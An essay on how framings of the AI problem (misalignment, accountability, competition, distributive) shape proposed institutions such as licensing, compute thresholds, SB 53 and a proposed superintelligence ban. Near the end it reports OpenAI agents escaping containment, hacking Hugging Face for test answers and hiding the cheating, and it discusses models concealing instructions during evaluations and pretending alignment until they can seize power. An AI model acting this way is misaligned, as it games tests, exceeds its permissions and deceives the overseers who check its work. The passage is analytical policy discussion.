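# How definitions of the AI governance problem shape the institutions proposed

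## Four definitions of the problem and why the choice might matter

AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, technical standards, company rules and international agreements that people use to try to influence how others build and use artificial intelligence. The engineers, lawyers, trade unionists, diplomats and generals involved disagree about what needs governing. Some fear that a future system will permanently escape human control. Others point to software that already ranks job applicants and whose owners rarely have to answer for its mistakes. Many officials care most about which country gets ahead. Still others ask who will collect the profits and who will lose work.

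People in these groups also want different institutions, such as a licensing authority, a right to sue, an export control or a tax. Their definitions of the problem may not explain this difference, or determine which institutions get built. Governments often build the institutions they already know how to build, and find a problem to justify them later.

### What a framing contains

A framing is a definition of a problem that covers the harm, its cause, who is responsible and what people should do about it. The scheme comes from communication research. Robert Entman proposed it in *Framing* (1993) to clarify a word that scholars in many disciplines used loosely. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A text may perform only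 some of these four functions. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war, in which journalists treated certain civil wars abroad as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

A framing's omissions matter as much as what it includes. Entman recalls that in the American debate before the first war with Iraq, news coverage presented only two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely to follow. Because negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was left out, hardly anyone had to argue against it.

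Experiments and surveys suggest that wording of this kind affects what people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked subjects to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Of the subjects told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent of those told that 400 people would die under it. A second example, from surveys about AIDS, is closer to the choice of an institution. Most Americans supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. In both cases, though, respondents chose among options a researcher had given them, which is very different from designing an agency. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not establish that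 it influenced anyone who read it.

### Four framings of AI

In the misalignment framing, the main problem is powerful AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, with catastrophic and perhaps irreversible results. Its advocates look ahead to superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, so they focus on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given time. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined a statement in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established organisation in this camp, called for a coordinated international response to halt AI development, or regulate it strictly, before it becomes unmanageable. Because compensation is useless if the harm is final, advocates favour rules that developers must meet before they build or release a system.

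In the accountability framing, the main problem is that AI systems already in use cause harm, and their makers and users do not have to answer for it. The 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, from Schneier on Security, calls the people who hold roughly this view reformers. Its examples of their concerns include systems that mark down résumés with feminine wording, racist policing, and the traumatic, low-paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. These harms have victims who can testify. Advocates rely mainly on rules that assign blame and remedy after harm has occurred, though many also want audits before a system goes into use, and some want communities to be able to refuse a system outright.

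The competition framing defines the main problem as which state or alliance leads in AI and what follows for its security and power. The same essay calls its advocates warriors. Some of them talk about terrorists with access to weapons of mass destruction, and others about the United States losing an arms race with China. Schneier on Security adds that it is usually easier to avoid oversight and limits on profit when a technology is critical to national defence. People who hold this framing often want more AI at home and less abroad, so the same definition can support both subsidies and prohibitions.

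The distributive framing is the view that the main problem is how people and countries divide the benefits, burdens and control of AI. It is seldom treated as a separate camp. None of the three groups in Oldenburg and Papyshev's study or the three factions in the Schneier essay corresponds to it, although the essay does propose a publicly directed AI developer as a counterweight to private firms. The framing needs separate treatment because holding companies accountable does not produce the distribution that supporters of this framing want. A company could pass every audit, compensate everyone its products injured, and still keep most of the gains from a technology that put its customers' staff out of work.

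The table compares the four definitions. The primary harm is the one a definition's advocates treat as the reason for governing, and they rank other harms against it. The population centred is the people whose interests the advocates put first and whose evidence or consent they seek. The last column gives typical instruments, or tools of governance, and the bodies that would use them. In that column, "compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models.

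| Framing | Primary harm | Population centred | Responsible party | Evidence accepted | Typical institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Permanent loss of human control over AI | Everyone alive, and future generations | Developers of frontier models, and states that let them race | Capability tests, experiments on model behaviour, theoretical argument | A licensing or testing authority; international limits on compute |
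| Accountability | Discrimination, surveillance and injury from systems now in use | People subject to AI decisions; workers who build the systems | Companies and public agencies that make or use the systems | Documented incidents, audits, testimony | Auditors and regulators with powers to inspect; courts that award damages |
| Competition | A rival's lead in AI | Citizens of one state or alliance | Rival governments, and officials at home who let a lead slip | Intelligence assessments, comparisons of chips, talent and models | Export controls; security agencies; state investment in domestic capacity |
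| Distributive | Gains and control for a few, costs for the rest | Workers, poorer countries, communities with little say | Firms and states that hold the compute, data and capital | Figures on wages, ownership and access | Taxes; public compute; seats for excluded groups in decision-making |

These are ideal types, simplified for comparison, and many people hold several of them at once. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, make this case about the best-known quarrel in the field, between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that it disregarded harms the industry was already causing. According to Bristow and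 colleagues, the two sides disagree partly because one thinks uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible, while the other gives them a negligible chance in the foreseeable future. The paper also finds that both sides worry about competitive pressure among developers, doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policy proposals.

That last observation is a problem for the view that definitions dictate institutions. If people who define the problem differently can want the same law, something besides the definition must influence their choice, or their definitions must overlap more than they admit.

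A fifth position, acceleration, does not appear in the table because its holders define regulation as the problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev use a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to represent it. In Entman's scheme, the manifesto's harm is stagnation, the cause is regulators and sceptics, the moral judgement is that optimism is a duty, and the remedy is to leave builders and markets alone. Accelerationists often side with advocates of the competition framing because both think domestic regulation helps rivals, but the alliance may end if a government bars a company from selling abroad. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed only one text for each camp, so their study shows how prominent advocates argue but not how many people agree with them.

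### One decision, four readings

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but found that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

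An advocate of the misalignment framing would point out that a private company decided by itself which tests to run and what result was too dangerous. Next time, a company might run fewer tests or release the model anyway. An obvious remedy would be to require testing and give an outside body the power to stop a release. The framing fits this case only loosely, because Anthropic's stated concern was what people might do with the model. It is still relevant because hacking ability would be extremely useful to an AI system acting against its makers' wishes.

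Under the accountability framing, the main concern is what happens after the handover. Someone at a selected organisation might misuse the model, or news of a flaw might leak before engineers repair it, letting an attacker into a hospital's records. To decide who is liable, a court would need records of who had access, what they found and when they told the software's maintainers.

A defence official might see the same model as a national security asset, because it could help a country fix vulnerabilities in its own networks and find them in an adversary's. Such an official would think a government should oversee the selection of partners, and would see the urgent risk as a rival stealing the model or building one as capable. This view leads to proposals for export controls, security rules for laboratories and perhaps priority access for the state.

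The distributive complaint is that the listed organisations could protect themselves early, while a small bank or a poor country's electricity company had to wait. How serious this is depends on facts that matter little to the other readings. If the chosen organisations repair software that everyone uses, the others are protected too. And if Epoch AI is right that the gain in finding flaws was unclear, the excluded organisations may have lost little. Someone who still objected would ask for subsidised access, or for a say in drawing up the next list.

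The four readings share the same account of what Anthropic did but differ on which missing fact to look for next, and each search leads to a different office.

### From definition to institution

If the definition of a problem determines which institution is proposed, it does so through several steps, most of which writers on public policy have described. The first is that the definition directs officials' attention. Once officials define the danger as loss of control, they commission tests of frontier models, and no one counts the job applications that AI systems reject.

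A story about causes comes next, an idea the political scientist Deborah Stone developed in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). Stone distinguishes four kinds of story, which a textbook chapter, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, explains with examples. An accidental cause is fate or bad luck, as in a flood. An intentional cause involves people who knowingly did harm, such as cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of the danger. A mechanical cause works through an intermediary without a will of its own, such as a machine or an official who applies a rule to the letter. An inadvertent cause is the unforeseen side effect of a well-meant policy.

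Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose and a patient dies. If this was a fluke, the response may be a relief fund and no new rule. If the vendor knew about the fault, the obvious responses are damages and punishment. If the nurse followed the recommendation because hospital procedure left no room for judgement, the natural response is to rewrite the procedure. If the hospital bought the system to reduce errors but introduced a new kind of error, the lesson is to test before buying. Each explanation makes a different remedy seem obvious, although Stone's categories do not logically entail any of them.

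The misalignment framing fits the scheme badly because its advocates describe a machine that would act on goals nobody meant to give it, whereas the device in the mechanical story is obedient. They therefore have to place responsibility further back, with the developers who built something they could not control, which is one reason their rules apply so early.

A responsible party is also a target, and its reputation may affect the tool that officials choose. Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, sort groups by political power and public image:

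- Advantaged groups, such as business and scientists, have power and a good name. Officials offer them subsidies, information and technical help. When they must impose a burden they start with self-regulation, and move to standards and charges if that fails.
- Contenders, such as the rich or big unions, have power and a bad name. They receive burdens that look heavier than they are, in complex and vague statutes, along with benefits that few outsiders notice.
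- Dependents, such as children, attract sympathy but lack power, and receive symbolic gestures and thin resources.
- Deviants, such as criminals, have neither power nor sympathy, and receive coercion.

An AI laboratory could plausibly belong in either of the first two groups. Advocates of the competition framing present it as a team of scientists on whom the country depends. Schneider and Ingram noticed this pattern in 1993, when US science and technology policy sent more than $75 billion a year to large corporations and universities on grounds of defence and competitiveness. Advocates of the accountability and distributive framings are more likely to present the laboratory's owners as tycoons. If the theory is right, the image of scientists leads to grants and voluntary commitments, while the image of tycoons leads to a law that sounds severe but does less than it seems to.

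The theory had little direct evidence behind it when it appeared. Schneider and Ingram placed groups according to how a hypothetical official might see them, and acknowledged that nobody had yet studied how elected officials actually saw these groups. Robert Lieberman called their reasoning "circular", because policies also shape the images that supposedly produce them. Schneider and Ingram replied in *Social Construction (Continued)*, their exchange with Lieberman, that they wanted to understand how images shape policies, which then affect how citizens see themselves and take part in politics. Images and policies may well shape each other, but that makes it hard to tell which came first.

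Carol Bacchi studies how policies shape the definition of a problem. In *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach* (2012), Bacchi starts with a proposed solution and works back to the problem it implies. For example, a government that recommends training to improve women's chances of promotion represents their lack of training as the obstacle. Six questions guide the analysis, including what the representation assumes, what it leaves unproblematic and what effects it has. Bacchi asks analysts to apply the same questions to their own proposals. A more recent book by Bacchi changes the list of questions, according to Foucault News' *Carol Bacchi, What's the Problem Represented to Be?* (2026).

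The method works well on AI rules. A law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute implies that the danger comes from scale, and it does not treat a small firm's biased hiring tool as a problem. A right to appeal against an automated decision implies that the danger lies in individual errors, and it gives no protection against a model that no one outside the laboratory has used. Once either law is in force, an agency hires experts and collects data on the danger that the law addresses, and the other danger becomes harder to see.

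But an analyst who infers the definition from the institution will always find that the two agree. Bacchi's method helps identify what a law takes for granted. Bacchi does not offer it as a test of cause and effect, and says its focus is not strategic framing. Finding out whether anyone's definition of the problem produced the law takes evidence from outside the text.

### Ready-made solutions and the people who hold them

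The rival explanation is that solutions come first and are attached to problems later. Its best-known source is the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of the US federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon rejected the idea that politicians identify a problem, officials produce a range of solutions and the politicians then pick the best. In his account, problems, solutions and politics develop in three separate streams. Attention shifts quickly from one problem to the next, but a workable solution may take years to prepare, so specialists develop solutions in advance. "Policy entrepreneurs", people with the persistence and connections to promote a favourite measure, then wait for a problem to attach it to. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet in a brief "window of opportunity", but most windows close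 unused.

Some solutions are first proposed to address a different problem, to justify the work of an existing public body, or to help in an election. To last until a policy window opens, a proposal has to look technically feasible, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost, and have some chance of acceptance by the public and elected officials. A proposal can meet all of these criteria without being the best response to the current problem.

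AI governance offers plenty of material for this account. Export controls, professional licences, product liability and corporate taxes all existed before anyone trained a frontier model, as did the ministries, courts and revenue offices that administer them. Mythos Preview would give an official who had already drafted a testing law a convenient reason to propose it, and would do the same for a colleague with a draft export control.

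Cairney and Zahariadis describe how Britain, France and Germany came to adopt the same broad instrument, privatisation, in different ways, drawing on an earlier study by Zahariadis. In Britain, the problem was a new government's unwillingness to invest in nationalised industries. The French rationale put more weight on competition within industries, and in Germany the opportunity to privatise was tied to reunification. The details and effects of privatisation also varied by country and industry.

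Influential groups can keep a dispute off the agenda, crowd it out with a lesser one, or adopt a framing that suits them. Schneier on Security suggested that the heads of leading AI companies may have been doing the last of these when they asked for regulations against criminals and terrorists, since rules that are expensive to follow tend to protect large firms from start-ups. Even Schneider and Ingram's theory allows for this. They write that officials may emphasise a goal because it has a credible link to a group they already wish to benefit or burden. In their example, the goal of reducing infant mortality could lead a government to help pregnant women or to punish them. It could fund health care for those at high risk, cut carcinogens, or make drug and alcohol use in pregnancy a crime.

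In a passage that Cairney and Zahariadis quote, Kingdon calls the content of ideas integral to decision-making and "far from being mere smokescreens or rationalizations". A definition of the problem can still help to decide which of the waiting solutions is adopted when a policy window opens. The framework's own weakness is measurement. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, but they also report the criticism that researchers define its terms differently. That flexibility lets researchers fit the framework to almost any law after the fact.

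### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict that a law's preamble will match its contents. A government that defined the problem first would write a consistent text, but so would one that chose the instrument first and hired a competent drafter. Consistency between framing and instrument is therefore weak evidence for either account, even if many documents show it.

Timing is more useful for telling whether a definition shaped the choice of institution or came afterwards. If it shaped the choice, the definition should appear first in the record, in hearings and early drafts, and a change in it should be followed by a change in who has duties, what evidence is required, or when the law applies. If the definition came afterwards, the instrument's sponsors should have proposed it for other reasons before the problem arose, and the language about AI should appear late in the drafting.

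If a body is given a new official purpose but keeps its staff, budget and legal powers, that is evidence for the rival account, and stronger evidence if it happens repeatedly. If definitions matter, two countries with similar industries and agencies but different definitions of the AI problem should build different institutions. If they build the same ones, or if the powers of the lead ministry predict the outcome better than their definitions do, definitions probably matter less.

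An experiment can test one step in this process by giving randomly chosen people different definitions of the same problem and measuring whether their support for a licence or a tax changes. Finding no change would seriously weaken the first account, but finding one would show only that definitions can affect voters' preferences, not that those preferences shape legislation. The sociologist John Campbell (2002) found this gap throughout research on ideas and policy, where studies often do a poor job of pinpointing the mechanism. He urged scholars to identify who is promoting an idea and under what institutional conditions such people have influence.

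Both accounts can also be partly right. Officials may choose a familiar instrument because it already exists, then adjust its scope to fit their definition of the problem. The agency and its legal powers would then be old, but the definition would affect details such as whether the rules cover a model because of the compute used to train it or because of how a hospital uses it, and who has the right to complain.

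## The argument from catastrophic misalignment and the institutions it supports

People who fear catastrophic misalignment share a basic argument, but they propose different institutions because they disagree about how strong each step is. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the fullest public statements of the argument. MIRI has worked on the technical side of the question for two decades.

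Two much shorter texts have drawn far more attention. The one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, with a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the letter has more than 50,000 signatories and that the ban would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and with "strong public buy-in". CyberScoop reported that the letter also mentions unemployment, loss of dignity and national security, so someone could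 sign it without accepting MIRI's reasoning.

### The premises

MIRI begins by arguing that computers that learn to do a task at all usually go on to do it much better than people, and it sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of Go to beating every human player in three days. AI can also speed up AI research, which would make progress accelerate. There is now some evidence of this. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

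The next premise is that a very capable system will pursue goals persistently. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but never stops trying to win. Anything that can finish a long project in a messy world must work around obstacles in the same way. A person who tries to switch the system off or change its goal is also an obstacle, so on this account the danger requires neither malice nor a survival instinct.

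MIRI then argues that developers cannot reliably choose an AI system's goals. Engineers train a modern system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and they cannot inspect it to find out what goals it has learned. MIRI distinguishes the problem of *outer alignment*, picking a goal that would be safe for a powerful system to carry out, from that of *inner alignment*, getting any particular goal into the system. It considers inner alignment more basic and illustrates it with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures that like sugar and fat, a preference that matched good nutrition until people invented junk food.

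Finally, failure may be irreversible. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more control, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would compete with humans for both, and MIRI expects it to win. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but the first real test of such a system's safety would come when it could take over, and if it failed that test, nobody would be left to learn from it. Advocates therefore want controls in place before any failure occurs.

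MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively. Others who take the danger seriously give lower or vaguer figures. MIRI quotes Hinton calling 10 percent within 20 years a reasonable number for governments and, on another occasion, giving a figure of more than 50 percent. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10 to 90 percent.

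Some of this spread comes from the structure of the argument. Suppose it has four steps: someone builds superintelligence, it pursues goals persistently, the goals are wrong, and the result is fatal. A person who gives each step a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 6 percent for all four. To reach 90 percent, the steps must average about 97 percent each. MIRI replies, in effect, that the steps don't depend on narrow conditions, because most possible goals would be bad for humans and many routes lead to the same outcome.

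### How the premises lead to institutions

If capability can jump, officials need warning before a dangerous model exists. Compute thresholds are meant to provide it. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but nobody knows exactly what the resulting model will be able to do. The threshold is only a proxy, and it will miss a dangerous model trained with little computation, but regulators can use it to decide which developers to watch and which models to test. Britain and the United States already have government institutes that test models, and a 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by congress.wiki, would oblige developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme. The bill defines "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior", terms that come from the misalignment framing.

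Doubt about an AI system's goals supports licensing, because a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for risks including loss of control, and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

But MIRI's premises undermine the case for a licence as well as supporting it. A test can show that a model is able to design a weapon, but MIRI denies that any test of behaviour could show that a superintelligence has good goals, since one with bad goals would have every reason to act well until it could seize power. If MIRI is right, a licensing authority could never properly approve a superintelligent model, and the licence would amount to a ban. People who expect tests to improve, or who expect researchers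 to learn to inspect a model's internal workings, can consistently support a licence that developers might obtain.

Because this argument holds that a catastrophe could not be reversed, it calls for the power to halt AI development beforehand. MIRI's immediate priority is an "off switch" for frontier development. Governments would identify the developers, track the specialised hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who may order a shutdown. MIRI hopes for support from people who reject the extinction argument, since the same controls could stop a lesser accident, such as AI systems stuck in loops that flood the internet with traffic.

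The argument for an international agreement is that the danger is the same whoever builds the system. A careful company that stops does not restrain a careless one, and MIRI thinks controls in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. The agreement would need verification, because each party would fear that the others were cheating. Hardware is useful for verification too, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's goals.

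Advocates of the misalignment framing nearly all want action before a model is released, but they disagree about what that action should be. Whether they favour published tests, a licence or a worldwide ban depends on how likely they think catastrophe is and how far they trust the tests.

### Whose interests count, and who gets to judge

This argument centres on all of humanity, because the harm would reach everyone. MIRI holds that a superintelligence would kill its makers whether they worked for a company or an army, in a democracy or a dictatorship. The argument also covers people who might otherwise be born later, because extinction would prevent their lives. They cannot vote or testify, so someone living has to speak for them.

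No one has yet experienced such a catastrophe, so the evidence consists of tests and theoretical arguments, which few people can assess. This gives technical experts more authority, and MIRI would give them a great deal. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would work, because the programme would have to answer only to experts willing to reject every bad proposal, and there are too few of them.

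That shortage helps explain why MIRI prefers a ban. A licensing office needs staff who can tell a sound safety argument from one that only seems sound, whereas much of the work of enforcing a ban is tracking hardware. The 2025 call for a prohibition gives experts less power in one respect, since lifting the ban would require public support as well as scientific consensus.

### The expected-loss calculation

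People often compare an uncertain catastrophe with a certain but smaller harm by multiplying the size of each by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of killing all of them equals 80 million expected deaths.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems now in use were certain to cause 100,000 deaths over the same period if nobody regulated them. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so it would be the larger expected loss if its probability exceeded 1 in 80,000. Someone who thinks the misalignment argument is almost certainly wrong can therefore still rank extinction first.

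Counting future people raises the expected loss. If *p* is the probability of extinction, *F* the number of people who would otherwise live later, and *w* the weight each of them gets relative to a living person, the expected loss is *p* × (8 billion + *w* × *F*). The table sets *F* at 100 billion, roughly the number of births over the next 800 years at about today's rate. Its last column counts any probability below 1 in 100,000 as zero.

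| Probability of extinction | Living people only (*w* = 0) | Future people at full weight (*w* = 1) | Full weight, tiny probabilities ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10.8 billion | 10.8 billion |
| 1% | 80 million | 1.08 billion | 1.08 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 10.8 million | 10.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 108,000 | 0 |

In the first three rows, extinction outranks the 100,000 certain deaths whatever one thinks about future people. In the last row, the ranking depends entirely on ethics. Some philosophers hold that nobody is harmed by never being born, which sets *w* at zero and ranks the certain deaths first. Giving future people full weight narrowly puts extinction first, but applying the cut-off puts the certain deaths first again.

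Larger values of *F* make the calculation harder to trust. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that a billion people at a time, living for a century each over a billion years, would make 10^16 lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10 million lives, so almost any speculative danger to humanity would outrank almost any real one. That is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities, especially guessed ones. But a cut-off that ignores them has its own defect, because an analyst could divide one risk of 1 in 10,000 into a hundred scenarios of 1 in a million each, and the cut-off would then exclude them all.

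None of this applies to MIRI's argument. Its 90 percent estimate implies 7.2 billion expected deaths even when counting only people alive today, so the dispute with MIRI is about its premises.

The size of the danger is also weak evidence of a particular institution's value. An authority that cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8 million expected lives. One that cut it by a millionth of a percentage point would save 80, and a modest product-safety rule could save more. Nobody has measured how much any AI institution changes the probability. The calculation should also include what the institution costs and any deaths that a medicine it delayed would have prevented.

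### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, shows how legislators turned this kind of fear into a legal definition. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

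- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the last item, and part of the second, concern misalignment. The weapons clause is about misuse by people.

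SB 53's definition leaves out many serious harms. A hiring system that wrongly rejected two million applicants would not cause the kind of injury it requires. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice and 200 people died in 200 separate homes, the deaths would not count, because they would not be a single incident and bad medical advice is not among the kinds of conduct the definition lists. A cyberattack that killed 40 people and cost $900 million would miss both thresholds, and mass unemployment would not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could include a mistake by the armed forces. Other laws may cover these harms, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for federal rules on catastrophic risk, would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. But the specialised reports that SB 53 requires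 will contain little about them.

The threshold was a political choice. An earlier draft analysed by California State Assembly staff set it at more than 100 people and would have required outside audits from 2030. Legislators lowered the number, which widened the law, and replaced the audit requirement with a duty only to describe how developers use third parties to assess risk.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, about five to eight companies according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers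 have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which includes any loss of control that injures even one person. Breaches of these duties carry civil penalties. A company that has published the required documents does not need the state's permission to release its model.

### The institutions of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far more coercive measure in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is a much lower threshold than exceeding the best humans at nearly everything. The bill would permanently ban such systems and create a cabinet-level department, advised by a board of experts, with authority to supervise their destruction.

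The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would also pause work on other advanced systems until the department had staff and rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes these as systems trained using 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's figure. After the pause, developers would need a federal charter. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Individuals who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence and could use export controls.

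This bill contains nearly every instrument in the misalignment argument. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Schneider and Ingram theorized that officials give powerful groups with bad reputations burdens that look heavier than they are. The bill fits that prediction rather well, because it is severe, has little prospect of passing, and targets people its sponsors call "AI oligarchs" in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

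The bill has a serious drafting flaw. It would also prohibit any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason magazine pointed out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can automate research. If they can, the bill would permanently outlaw current frontier models, although Casar presented the measure for most advanced systems as a temporary pause. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

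Apart from the US government's release controls of June 2026, the companies have made the decisions to stop. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*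 (December 2026) and found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both claims can be right, because a pause may shrink one company's lead considerably while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This system resembles MIRI's off switch, but it covers only one company, and that company's managers control it. They can order their staff to stop, but competitors can continue, and the managers can end a pause whenever they like.

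Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The evaluators' main leverage is publicity, which can embarrass a company into stopping a training run but cannot force it to. Amodei wants legislation to go further. The table of contents of Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) includes embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement among the principles proposed for that legislation.

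### Objections and replies

Critics call the premises speculative. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and chess programs and evolution are only analogies. MIRI also cites experiments. In one, a model kept its instructions secret during evaluations and reasoned incompetently about when to lie, but Anthropic's researchers had trained it with those secret instructions.

During a safety exercise in 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and exchanged messages acknowledging that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The incident supports the premise that capable systems will work around human restrictions to finish a task, and it shows that this can happen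 without anyone intending it. It gives much less support to the claim that such systems will seek power because it is useful, since the agents were looking for test answers, or to the claim that people will be unable to stop them, since people discovered what the agents had done.

Miotti (2026) concludes in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act without waiting for another "warning shot". A sceptic could answer that frequent, visible failures are what allow engineers to correct a technology. MIRI responds that we can learn little from a system with no real chance of taking over about one that has a chance. This makes its position difficult to test, because bad behaviour counts as confirmation and good behaviour might be a pretence. The position could still be true, but confidence above 90 percent therefore rests mostly on theory.

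Another objection is that a superintelligence would still need factories, electricity and experiments that take time. MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than humans. It concedes that they would not develop technology ten thousand times faster, just as a much faster car does not shorten the time spent in the shop. MIRI expects them to get round the delay with simulation, careful planning and very small machines that run experiments quickly, but it does not estimate how much time these methods would save. METR's finding of faster progress concerns well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a factory could be built.

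Some economists' reasoning suggests that even a superior AI would gain from trading with humans. MIRI answers that trade ends when one side gains more by taking over, and that people replaced horses once they had cars. This reply holds only if AI can already do without human labour and defeat human resistance, which is what the objection disputes. If physical limits slow AI down, officials would have more time to notice trouble and respond, and monitoring with the power to halt development would look better than an immediate worldwide ban.

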